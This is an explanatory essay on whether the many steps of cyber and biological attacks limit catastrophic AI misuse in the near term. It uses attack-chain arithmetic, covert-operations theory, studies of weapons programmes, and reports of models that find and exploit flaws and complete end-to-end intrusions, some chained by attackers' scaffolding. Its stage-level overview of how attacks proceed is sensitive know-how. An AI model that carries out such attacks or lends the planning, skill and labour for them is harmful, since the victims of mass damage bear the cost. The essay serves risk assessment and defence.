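# Do the many steps of a real attack limit catastrophic misuse of AI in the near term?

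## Attack chains and the arithmetic of friction

A serious cyberattack usually takes several steps. The attacker has to pick a target, get into its network, move from the first machine to the ones that matter, and only then steal, encrypt or wreck something. A biological attack also takes a series of steps, many of them in a laboratory. The ordered steps an attacker must complete, from choosing a target to causing the harm, are called an attack chain. Every step takes time and can fail. People who study the misuse of artificial intelligence disagree about how much this will protect the public over the next few years. AI may help attackers with some steps and leave others as hard as ever, and the hard ones could keep mass harm rare. Alternatively, it may be making so many steps quick and cheap that the length of the chain no longer matters much. The disagreement is mostly about evidence, but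 it is partly about arithmetic that is easy to get wrong.

### The stages of an attack

Computer security took the idea of an attack chain from the US military, which divides an attack on a target into finding, fixing, tracking, targeting, engaging and assessing. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), three analysts at the defence company Lockheed Martin, adapted the scheme to network intrusions in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*. They named seven stages, each a group of steps with one purpose: reconnaissance, weaponization, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. At the time, incident response mostly began after an intruder had got in. The paper pointed out that an intruder has to get through every stage, so a defender who blocks any one of them stops the intrusion. It concluded that such attackers have "no inherent advantage over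 defenders".

In 2013 MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, started ATT&CK, a more detailed catalogue of intruders' behaviour. It is organised by tactics, the purposes an intruder may have, and lists techniques for achieving each one. For attacks on organisations' networks, MITRE now lists fifteen tactics: reconnaissance, resource development, initial access, execution, persistence, privilege escalation, stealth, defense impairment, credential access, discovery, lateral movement, collection, command and control, exfiltration and impact. Older texts list fourteen because MITRE split one tactic, defense evasion, in two in April 2026, according to that month's edition of its *Updates* (2026). The October edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques.

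The ATT&CK catalogue does not show how many steps an attack takes. According to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the kill chain's phases come in order, whereas ATT&CK tactics are unordered and an intrusion may not include all of them. A tactic may also take a dozen steps in one network and only one in another.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenAI's division of a biological attack into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. It sorts stages by the kind of barrier the attacker faces. At ideation, the barrier is mostly information. At later stages, it is mostly physical or a matter of tacit knowledge, which is practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to pass on in writing. A tool that mainly supplies information will help more at some stages than at others.

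### Friction, uplift and catastrophe

Friction is the time, cost, skill and chance of failure that each step adds to an attack. It usually varies from step to step. The bottleneck is the stage that most limits whether an attacker completes the whole chain, or how fast. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) looked for bottlenecks in seven typical kinds of cyberattack, using timelines of real breaches and experts' estimates of the time, effort and knowledge each phase requires. They acknowledge that such estimates are subjective and vary with the case. Their main concern is that AI could sharply reduce the resources needed for the stages that have kept complex attacks in the hands of well-resourced groups.

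Uplift is how much better a person's results are with AI than with the same resources but no AI. The measured uplift depends on the baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses attackers who make little or no use of AI as the baseline. OpenAI's safety framework, as Anterola and colleagues quote it, uses the tools available in 2021. A company that compared each new model with the previous year's could report little uplift every year while total uplift kept growing.

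"Near term" here means the next one to three years, as in most near-term risk estimates. A limit on misuse that holds for three years may not hold for ten.

Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause mass harm. California put numbers on the harm in Senate Bill 53, a law of September 2025 that obliges large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk. The enacted text, available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an archive of AI laws, draws the line at the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, from a single incident. It also requires that the AI model did one of the following:

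- gave expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The law excludes information that people can already find elsewhere in much the same form. It also excludes much that most people would count as misuse. A thousand unconnected ransomware attacks costing $2 million each would do $2 billion in damage without meeting the law's threshold, because each is a separate incident. A cyberattack that a person directs closely, with AI as an assistant, appears to fall outside the cyberattack clause however much damage it does. The law's figures are therefore a good measure of catastrophe, but its conditions on conduct are too narrow to define misuse.

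### Chance, speed and numbers

The claim that friction limits catastrophic misuse can mean that any given attempt will probably fail, that an attempt takes a long time, or that few people are able to make one. Evidence for one of these claims may have no bearing on the others.

Published work on cyber risk makes similar distinctions. Rodriguez and colleagues separate capability uplift, which lets more people launch sophisticated attacks, from throughput uplift, which increases the scale and speed of attacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes efficacy uplift, a higher chance of success per attack, from volume uplift, a larger number of attacks. It adds target uplift, the ability to attack bigger, more valuable and better defended victims. Its measure of risk combines the number of attackers, the attempts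 each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the harm each success does.

An example shows why the claims have to be kept separate. Suppose that 100 people each attempt an attack once a year, with a 1 per cent chance of success. Each person will almost certainly fail, but if the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds within the year is 63 per cent. If AI then lets 1,000 people try at the same odds, the expected number of successes rises from one a year to ten. A low chance per attempt is therefore reassuring only when the number of attempts is also low.

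### Multiplying the steps

End-to-end completion means finishing every step of a chain, as opposed to doing well on some of them. Its probability is a product:

P(finish) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Each p is the chance of completing that step given that all the earlier steps succeeded. One cyber range (a simulated computer network for testing attackers or defenders) used to evaluate AI agents has a chain of 32 steps. An attacker who completes each step 95 per cent of the time would finish the whole chain 19 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent a step, the attacker would finish it 72 per cent of the time.

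These two numbers support both sides of the argument. An attacker who succeeds 95 per cent of the time at each step still fails four attacks out of five, so a high score on tests of separate skills can be a poor guide to success in whole attacks. But improving from 95 to 99 per cent, which would look minor on such a test, nearly quadruples the rate of finished attacks. The chance of completing every step falls to one half after about 14 steps with a 5 per cent failure rate per step, and after about 69 with a 1 per cent failure rate.

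When some stages of an attack are much harder than others, the effect of AI depends on which stages it improves. If an attack has five stages, four with a 90 per cent chance of success and one with 10 per cent, the attacker finishes 6.6 per cent of the time. AI that made success certain at the four easy stages would raise this only to 10 per cent, while AI that lifted the hard stage from 10 to 50 per cent would raise it to 33 per cent. Averaging the improvement over all five stages would hide this difference.

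Each step's chance of success must be calculated given that all the earlier steps succeeded. As Anterola and colleagues note, multiplying these conditional chances gives the exact chance that the whole attack succeeds. The steps do not have to be independent. The result is wrong if the success rates come from everyone who might attempt each step, because the people who reach the later steps are better than average. Suppose that half of all attackers have a 1 per cent chance of failing at each step and the other half have a 10 per cent chance. The average failure rate at the first step is 5.5 per cent, and if that rate applied to all 32 steps, 16 per cent of attackers would finish. In fact 38 per cent finish, nearly all of them from the skilled half. Among the attackers who remain at each step, the failure rate falls from 5.5 per cent at the first step to about 1.4 per cent at the last, even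 though no individual attacker improves.

This effect has complicated the study of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) looked at results on 170 software, cybersecurity and reasoning tasks from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model in which agents have a constant risk of failure for each minute a task would take a human fitted the results about as well as METR's own curve. Under that model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50 per cent chance of completing a one-day task has a 25 per cent chance of completing a two-day task. An agent can complete tasks 99 per cent of the time only if they are about a seventieth as long as those it completes half the time. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that agents at the time recovered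 poorly from their own mistakes.

He has since changed his mind, and in 2026 concluded that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves of success against task length cannot show whether this is true, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same curve as a falling risk. Repeated runs of the same task can distinguish the two, but only under assumptions that METR's data cannot verify. Under those assumptions, the repeated runs in an earlier METR release are evidence against a constant or falling average risk for all five frontier models, while in a later release the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. Even the clearer result, from the earlier release, may only mean that human working time is a loose measure of difficulty. An agent's record on short attack chains therefore does not determine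 its record on long ones, and extrapolating from it could give an estimate that is too high or too low.

### Retries and other routes

Real attackers can often try again after a failure, which the calculation so far has not allowed. If the attacker in the 32-step example can retry each failed step once, and the second try is independent of the first, the chance of completing a step rises from 95 to 99.75 per cent and the chance of finishing the chain rises from 19 to 92 per cent. Ten independent tries at the whole chain, with no retries of individual steps, give an 88 per cent chance of at least one success, so in this example one retry per step helps the attacker more than nine extra attempts at the whole chain.

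Friction arguments that multiply small failure rates over many steps are weakest when they ignore retries, since allowing a few removes most of the effect. But retrying is not always practical. Some failures alert the defender, and some use up materials, money or access that the attacker cannot replace. In other cases the attacker does not learn until much later that a step has failed, or cannot tell which step it was.

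Hutchins and colleagues built their defence on the first of these. Intruders have to reuse tools and infrastructure to keep their costs down, so defenders can learn something about the next attempt from each one. They illustrate this with three attempts by one group over seven months. The defenders blocked the first and discovered a previously unknown flaw by studying it. In the second, the intruders used the same flaw but got past the old detections by changing other stages. By the third, the defenders had countermeasures at most stages of the chain. All three attempts failed, and the later ones were not independent of those before them.

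Retries also don't help an attacker who lacks the ability to complete the chain. Suppose that 19 per cent of attackers can complete it every time and the rest never can. The success rate on the first try is 19 per cent, as before, but it is still 19 per cent after ten tries each. AI agents seem to fall somewhere between this case and fully independent tries. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's repeated runs in which 83 per cent of the sets were all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60 per cent expected if the runs were independent.

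| 32 steps, 95 per cent success on a first try at each | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|
| No retries | 19% |
| One independent retry at every step | 92% |
| One retry at 24 steps, none at the other eight | 62% |
| One retry at every step, but half of all failures end the attack | 43% |
| Ten independent tries at the whole chain | 88% |
| Ten tries each, where 19% of attackers always succeed and the rest never do | 19% |

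Attackers may also have more than one way through a stage. If two independent routes each work 60 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one works is 84 per cent. Anterola and colleagues account for this in network entry and in the acquisition and release stages of the biological chain, and note that multiplying the probabilities of one route per stage underestimates the chance of success. They leave a larger discrepancy unresolved. Multiplying stage estimates borrowed from ransomware gave an 8.4 per cent chance of success for a kind of network attack that one AI model had completed in six of ten test runs.

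Another simplification is that every step either succeeds or fails. An intruder who reaches half of the intended machines has failed by that standard but may still do great damage.

### Time

When AI speeds up only part of an attack, the rest limits how much time it can save. If an attack takes 100 days and AI makes 80 days of the work ten times faster, that work takes eight days and the whole attack takes 28. If AI speeds up only ten days of the work by the same factor, the attack still takes 91 days. The general rule, known in computer engineering as Amdahl's law, is that when AI speeds up a share f of the time by a factor s, the new total is the old one multiplied by (1 − f) + f/s. Even if the work AI speeds up took no time at all, the attack would take 20 days in the first case and 90 in the second.

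The share of an attack's time that AI can shorten therefore matters more than how much AI shortens it. AI may cut the time spent on writing and analysis to almost nothing without shortening the wait for other people to act or for a physical process to finish. When several people work in parallel, shortening a task that wasn't holding the others up saves no time overall.

Faster attacks also allow more attempts. In one year, a single attacker can make three consecutive 100-day attempts or thirteen 28-day attempts. If each attempt has an independent 19 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in the year is 48 per cent at the slower pace and 94 per cent at the faster one, with no change in the attacker's skill. Over a short period, the extra attempts can matter as much as a higher success rate, but only if the attacker remains free, supplied and unrecognised after each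 failure.

### The detection clock

Inside a victim's network, the attacker also has to act before the defender detects the intrusion. Suppose each day brings a 5 per cent chance of detection. A 14-day stay then goes unnoticed 49 per cent of the time, and a one-day stay 95 per cent of the time. Security firms track two related measures. Dwell time is the number of days between an intruder's entry and detection; at 5 per cent a day, its median would be 14 days. Breakout time is the time between an intruder's first foothold and movement to another machine, which is roughly how long defenders have to stop the intrusion from spreading.

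Because of this clock, speed alone makes an attacker more likely to succeed. In the 32-step chain without retries, the chance of completing every step is 19 per cent. If detection ends the attack and the steps take 14 days inside the network, the attacker also needs to go unnoticed for that long. The chance of that is 49 per cent, which lowers the overall chance of success to about 9 per cent. If the steps take one day, the overall chance is 18 per cent.

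The gain depends on the daily risk of detection staying the same, and it may not, because fast activity can be conspicuous. If doing 14 days' work in one day raised that day's chance of detection to 51 per cent, the attacker would gain nothing. Defenders can also use AI, which would raise the daily risk for slow and fast intruders alike. But detection stops an attack only if someone acts on it in time. Hutchins and colleagues observe that a defender who detects an intrusion at a late stage can assume the earlier stages have succeeded. If the intruder's aim is destruction rather than long-term spying, a day's delay in responding may be enough to achieve it.

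### What would have to be measured

A long chain, then, proves no bound by itself. The same 32 steps gave anything from 19 to 92 per cent in the table, with the same skill at each step, depending on what happens after a failure. The opposite inference is no safer: AI that does brilliantly on most of a chain may change little if one stage stays hard, slow or impossible to repeat. Whether friction limits catastrophic misuse over the short horizon depends on quantities that somebody has to measure:

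- how often attackers with AI complete the whole chain, and how often comparable attackers without AI do;
- the success rate at each stage among those who got through the earlier ones, and the number of separate routes through it;
- which stages allow a retry, what a failure costs, and how far a second try is independent of the first;
- how long each stage takes, and how much of the total AI cannot shorten;
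- the chance of detection per day, whether faster attackers raise it, and how quickly defenders respond;
- how many people would try once AI made them able to, and how often;
- how much harm one completed attack does, set against the line of 50 casualties or $1 billion.

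## The case that friction keeps near-term catastrophe unlikely

People who think friction protects the public argue that the largest harms require steps that are slow, easy to disrupt and hard to automate. They do not deny that attacks happen or that AI helps attackers. No single work makes the whole case, which combines a theory of covert operations, studies of biological weapons programmes, an essay on how AI spreads through society and an international review of the evidence on AI risks. The theory and the weapons studies predate ChatGPT and were not written to forecast what people would do with AI over the next one to three years.

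### The subversive trilemma

From the 1990s, many scholars expected cyberattacks to transform conflict between states, because computer networks are fast, global and easy to use anonymously. Maschmeyer, in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), tried to explain why the results had been modest. He treats hacking as a kind of subversion. A spy who infiltrates an institution turns its own rules and resources against it, and a hacker does the same with a computer system. Subversion costs less than war and is easier to deny. But the hacker has to work inside a system that someone else designed, and discovery usually ends the operation, because the victim can delete the malicious software and repair the flaw.

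An attacker therefore has to find a suitable weakness, exploit it unnoticed, gain control of the system unnoticed, and keep control long enough to produce the intended effect. In Maschmeyer's theory, the effort this takes limits three things:

- speed, the time from the start of an operation until it produces effects;
- intensity, which covers both how badly each target suffers and how many targets there are;
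- control, over the target system and over the consequences of interfering with it.

Other things being equal, improving an operation's speed, intensity or control tends to worsen the other two. An attacker in a hurry has less time to study the target, so mistakes and discovery become more likely. Reaching more machines creates more victims who might notice. Keeping tight control takes extra preparation and often means leaving some targets alone. Maschmeyer concludes that an operation can maximise at most two of the three, and that one aiming for both great intensity and tight control will move at a "glacial" pace. The exceptions, which he calls "unicorn" cases, involve hackers who are extraordinarily skilled and lucky.

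He tested the theory on five disruptive operations against Ukraine between 2014 and 2017, all attributed to Russia. He chose them because the attacker had almost every advantage. Russian spies had penetrated Ukrainian institutions, many Ukrainian industrial sites ran on Russian technology, and Sandworm, one of the most skilled hacking groups in the world, carried out four of the five operations. If the trilemma held there, it should hold for most attackers. The operations took three to 31 months to prepare and carry out, and Maschmeyer found that they did not measurably contribute to Russia's strategic goals.

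Two of the operations, NotPetya and BadRabbit, used largely the same code. NotPetya, in June 2017, spread automatically, destroyed data on a huge scale and hit many victims outside its intended targets. For BadRabbit, that October, Sandworm made the damage reversible and spread the malware manually. BadRabbit took twice as long to develop and affected only about 200 targets. The attackers gained control but lost speed and intensity, as the theory predicts.

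This is good evidence about what states can achieve with cyberattacks, but weaker evidence about catastrophe. The loss of control that made NotPetya a poor instrument of Russian policy would not bother an attacker who wanted to do as much damage as possible, and damage counts toward California's $1 billion threshold whether or not the attacker intended it. Maschmeyer also sets ransomware aside as unimportant in competition between states, though it matters a good deal to the total harm. The theory is more reassuring about large attacks that are precise and well timed than about indiscriminate ones.

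Maschmeyer also could not check, in any of the five cases, his prediction that raising speed lowers both intensity and control. That prediction matters most if AI mainly makes attackers faster. And because the trade-off holds "all else equal", better tools could still improve speed, intensity and control at once. He considered this briefly in 2021. He wrote that AI might give attackers better control over large operations by helping them map networks and direct their software, but that defenders would probably get better at detecting them, so he forecast that the trilemma would "likely remain relevant". He did not estimate which side would gain more.

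In *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"*, Healey (2022) objected that Maschmeyer's theory underrates cyber operations because it leaves out several key factors. Maschmeyer (2022) replied in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* that any operation relying on secret exploitation faces the trilemma, and that such operations become less effective as the attacker's goals become more important and more urgent. His argument applies to AI misuse only if mass harm is an important and urgent goal for the attacker.

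### Tacit knowledge

The argument about biological weapons depends more on people's know-how than on secrecy. Adalja (2015), in *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?*, describes what he calls the standard narrative, which he had often presented in lectures: science has simplified once-difficult experiments and dangerous organisms are common in nature, so the weapons are within many people's reach. In 2008 a US commission on weapons of mass destruction, reasoning along these lines, predicted an attack by 2013, most likely a biological one. No mass biological attack followed. Adalja credits Kathleen Vogel, who studies biological weapons, with recognizing that the narrative omits the large amount of tacit knowledge the work requires.

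Written instructions leave out many of the small adjustments that experienced workers make but couldn't list. Experienced workers can also recognise the cause of a failure when a newcomer would have to guess among several. People usually learn these skills by working beside someone who has them. On this view, giving more people access to the literature does little to increase the number who could build a weapon.

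Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, of George Mason University, extended the argument from individuals to whole organisations. *Barriers to bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) examined past weapons programmes, including those of the United States and the Soviet Union, and found that collecting the necessary information and expertise had not guaranteed success, because the outcome also depended on intangible factors. Her 2014 book of the same name draws on archives and long interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists, and describes development as difficult, slow and expensive, rarely achieving the expected results however much a government spent. Much of the trouble, according to a summary by George Mason University (2024), comes from how scientists share practices and learn from one another. Experience with civilian uses of biological agents also does not transfer easily to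 weapons.

If governments with money, trained scientists and years to work got poor results, a small group with a chatbot should expect worse. The group has to recruit people with the right experience, keep them together and get them to teach one another while hiding from the police. Help with the easy stages of an attack adds little while one stage stays hard, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's work suggests that biological weapons have a hard stage that information does not make much easier.

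According to the university's summary, she also thinks that new technologies, including AI, do not remove the barrier, because they create problems that take new expertise to solve. This has often been true of laboratory technology, but it is less obviously true of an AI tool that can answer questions about its own use.

The historical evidence has limits too. States wanted weapons they could produce repeatedly, store and rely on in war. A group planning a single attack can accept a much lower standard, so even if a state programme missed its targets, someone might still have been able to use its results to kill 50 people.

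### From capability to effect

Many warnings about AI misuse start from test scores, which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, think are a poor guide to what happens in the world. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) separates progress in AI methods from the development of useful applications, and both from adoption, when people change how they work. Each of the three has its own limits on how fast it can happen. The whole process took decades for electricity.

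One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples is the bar exam for American lawyers. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10 per cent of candidates, but the exam rewards knowledge, which language models are good at retrieving, and gives little weight to practical skills that are hard to test. More generally, they think that the easier a task is to score, the less it tends to resemble the complicated work that professionals do. They also describe a "capability-reliability gap". AlphaZero, a game-playing program, could learn chess in a few hours by playing against itself because losing a practice game does no harm. Self-driving cars also improved through practice, but this took more than two decades because mistakes on the road are dangerous.

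*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Kapoor and Narayanan, May 2026) explains that its argument about slow diffusion concerns jobs and the economy, though people often take it to mean that criminals will adopt AI as slowly as hospitals and law firms. An attacker, the essay says, "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". On misuse, it argues that defenders can benefit from AI as much as attackers do, and that society can make itself harder to damage.

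The many steps of an attack give defenders many places to intervene. In the 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a fraud in which an attacker uses AI to collect personal details, pick victims and write convincing emails. No single request to the model has to look harmful, and a model asked for a persuasive email has no information about whether it is for marketing or fraud. They conclude that training models to refuse will never be the main defence. Better defences come later in the chain: email filters, browsers that block malicious sites, operating systems that prevent unauthorised access, and trained staff. For biological attacks, the 2026 essay recommends screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, since an attacker still has to obtain supplies, access specialised equipment and apply tacit know-how.

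Kapoor and Narayanan support their optimism with the history of automated tools for finding software flaws. Such tools have outperformed unaided humans for years, and anyone could download them. Defenders had the same tools and better access to their own systems, and the tools became a core part of defence. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions were rough. When self-spreading malware first appeared, 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites and search engines. The two expect AI to cause trouble too, especially for schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, and they call governments' efforts to build resilience so far "underwhelming".

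*AI as Normal Technology* argues that society can keep catastrophic misuse unlikely if it invests in defenses at the later stages of an attack, but does not express confidence that it will. Citing the paper as proof that friction alone will keep such misuse unlikely overstates its claim.

### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), released in February with guidance from more than 100 experts, reviewed evidence published before December 2025. It found that AI was helping attackers to find software flaws, write malicious code and identify targets, but that nobody had reported a general-purpose AI system conducting an end-to-end cyberattack in the real world.

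They trace this to the length of the task, because AI agents could not reliably carry out long sequences of steps that depend on one another. The agents issued irrelevant commands, lost track of the state of the operation and failed to recover from simple errors without help. People therefore set the strategy, divided the work into manageable pieces and stepped in when something went wrong. Even in an intrusion reported in November 2025, in which attackers had automated 80 to 90 per cent of the effort, humans made the critical decisions. Test results were also uneven. One AI system placed in the top 3 per cent of a hacking contest for high-school students but solved nothing in a professional one. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) likewise reports that no model it covered completed a full attack chain.

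Bengio and colleagues were less definite about biological weapons. They report that some experts think acquiring equipment, obtaining regulated materials and carrying out complex procedures are still serious obstacles for novices. But it remained difficult to judge how much material barriers hold people back. In 2025, several AI developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons.

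The judgement on cyberattacks describes early 2026 but rests on evidence from 2025 or before, and it has dated quickly. One sign of this is Anterola and colleagues' example of an AI model that usually completed a network attack in tests. By July, DiMolfetta (2026) was reporting in *AI can now power every stage of a cyberattack* that researchers had found attackers using AI to identify flaws, generate commands and carry out parts of intrusions. Assisting at every stage is still less than completing a whole attack alone, but it leaves fewer points at which an attacker's lack of skill would stop the attack.

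Some attacks may also have gone unreported, and Bengio and colleagues note that incident reports rarely allow a confident conclusion about what AI contributed. A catastrophic attack need not be autonomous. Removing humans would mainly let attackers launch many more attacks, but people could be in charge throughout a single devastating one. In TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*, Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, said the lack of fully autonomous attacks "doesn't remove the risk" because attackers already use AI to do more with less expertise. The report by Bengio and colleagues is not wholly independent support for Narayanan and Kapoor, since Kapoor was one of its writers and Narayanan was one of its senior advisers.

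### What the arguments depend on

This friction is reassuring only if some stage of an attack stays difficult even with AI's help. For Maschmeyer, the difficult part is learning an unfamiliar system without being noticed. For Ben Ouagrham-Gormley it is practical skill and running a team, and for Bengio and colleagues it was keeping a long operation on course. One objection is that AI is improving at much of this. Studying complex systems and writing code to exploit them can take hackers months, by Maschmeyer's account, and AI can speed up both. Bengio and colleagues also report that AI can supply some tacit knowledge. OpenAI's o3 model, for example, outperformed 94 per cent of experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. Novices still need practice to perform an experiment, but AI can now give them much of the advice they used to lack.

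The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by AI forecasters, takes this objection furthest. The forecasters expect AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, and to become so capable that any list of things it cannot do will be useless. Even then, an attacker would need physical materials, so obtaining them is the step that AI seems least likely to make easy over the next few years.

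Maschmeyer's and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's arguments also depend on failure being a serious setback. In Maschmeyer's theory, an attacker who is discovered loses access that took a long time to gain. In a laboratory, failure uses up time and supplies and may teach a novice nothing. But an attacker who doesn't care which organisation suffers can abandon one victim and try the next, and AI reduces the effort each new attempt takes. AI could also help a novice work out why an experiment failed, which would make the second attempt more likely to succeed even if AI hadn't helped with the first. Over a long chain of steps, a few useful retries can make up for many small failures.

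Finally, the argument depends on defenders responding in time. Maschmeyer assumes that victims who discover an intruder will act, and Narayanan and Kapoor rely on defenders more than anyone else does. Johnson (2026), in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, found that experts in September 2026 still thought familiar security measures and policy choices could largely control the threat. But many organisations have not adopted those measures, despite having had them available for a long time. Schneier, in *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That*, discusses a statement on AI by the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. He points out that security professionals have made the same recommendations for years, and they came up at a 1998 congressional hearing on weak government security. Defenders now have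 less time, however. The Five Eyes warn that assumptions about cyber risk can now go out of date "in months, not years".

The argument from tacit knowledge is the only one of the three that does not depend on defenders, because a group that cannot do the laboratory work will fail even if nobody is watching it.

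## The case that AI removes the friction

Most of the people who think AI is removing the friction build AI models, test them or defend networks for governments. They argue that a long chain of steps is much less of an obstacle if a model can do work that used to need scarce, skilled people, because the attacker can run the model again after a failure and run many copies at once. In biology they make the narrower claim that much of the know-how that has held novices back can be put into words, so a language model can supply it.

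### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives the clearest account of what it would mean for AI to remove the friction. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, uses this policy to decide which models need special safeguards. The policy has two thresholds. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical if it creates a new kind of risk. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That is far above California's line, so an attack carried out with a model's help could cross California's line and still fall well short of OpenAI's definition.

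For cybersecurity, OpenAI wrote the idea of friction into the definition of High. The threshold covers any model that "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. The expected result is many more of the attacks that already happen. A model reaches Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

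- without human help, it can find zero-days (flaws that the software's makers don't know about) of every severity in many hardened critical systems, and develop working ways to exploit them;
- it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when a user gives it only a high-level goal.

Under the second condition, the attacker needs only an intention, because the model provides the plan, skill and labour. OpenAI fears that a single actor could then cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems, and that defenders would struggle to predict a new kind of attack.

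Only the second condition requires a model to complete an attack from start to finish. A model could reach Critical by finding and exploiting flaws, which is a small part of most attack chains, without being able to finish an attack.

### Why OpenAI rated Astra Critical

When OpenAI published the framework in April 2025, it thought that even its most advanced models could not pose severe risks in biology or cybersecurity with their safeguards off. One of its models scored 27 per cent on a hacking exercise in August 2025, and another scored 76 per cent in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). In February 2026 OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating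 for Astra, an unreleased model. It rated the model Critical on 1 September and released it as GPT-6 Astra two days later.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra had a perfect score on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have come across those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two unreported flaws during the test. In trials led by experts, it also found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and combined them into working attacks.

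Almost all of this bears on the first condition. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains the rating in the same terms, saying that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models, provided support for the second condition on 1 December. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that Astra and its successor got through AISI's hardest cyber range in every completed run, with no human help and no planted route. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI concluded that the models could devise and carry out a new end-to-end attack on a hardened target from a high-level goal.

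This is the best evidence that the friction is weakening. In February, Bengio and colleagues could still attribute the absence of autonomous attacks to agents' inability to keep a long operation on course, but that explanation no longer fits the best models, at least in a test network.

### The links between stages

Someone who attacks a network with a chatbot's help still has to read each answer, decide what to do next and start the next stage. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argues that the most dangerous attackers have begun to automate this work. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It matched each account's activity to MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue and gave the account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the user's threat profile, the model's contribution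 and the actual or potential harm.

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) found that skill and number of techniques, which security teams have long used to judge intruders, were weak guides to risk among 832 users. The number of techniques had a correlation of only 0.27 with the risk score, and technical skill had a correlation of 0.28 with the rest of the score. The least skilled users drew on about 16 techniques on average, and the most skilled on about 20. The stage at which people used the model was more informative. Only 54 used it to move through a network they had entered, and they scored 56.4 on average, against 46.8 for the whole group.

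Guru and colleagues expect even that difference to fade as more attackers use AI inside networks. They think the lasting difference will be scaffolding, the software that attackers build around a model so it can move from one stage to the next with little or no human input. Their main example is an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. It got the maximum score of 100, although the attackers used 30 techniques and dozens of medium-risk users used at least as many. ATT&CK has no entry for this sort of coordination.

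If Anthropic is right, the need for a competent person between the steps used to slow attacks down, and counting the steps an attacker can perform doesn't measure that. Because scaffolding is software, many unskilled groups can use what one skilled group builds.

The data support this less firmly than the argument suggests. The argument relies heavily on one campaign, and because the score counts the model's contribution, an attacker who leaves most of the work to the model will tend to score highly. Guru and colleagues also add the parts of the score together, where a conventional risk formula would multiply them, so a case with one part missing still scores above zero. They acknowledge that the result does not predict whether an attack will succeed. The share of users at medium risk or above rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second, but better detection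 may account for some of the rise. Most of the accounts (560 of 832) used AI to write malicious software, a preparatory task, and far fewer used it in the later stages. One would expect the same pattern if the later stages were still holding attackers up.

### Months rather than years

In June 2026 the heads of the Five Eyes countries' cyber agencies wrote that the most advanced models would transform both attack and defence, and added, "The timeline is not years, it is months." They also wrote in their statement, *The AI shift in cyber risk*, that AI lowers barriers for malicious actors and shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation. The statement is an appeal to business leaders and contains no data, so readers have to take the forecast on the agencies' authority.

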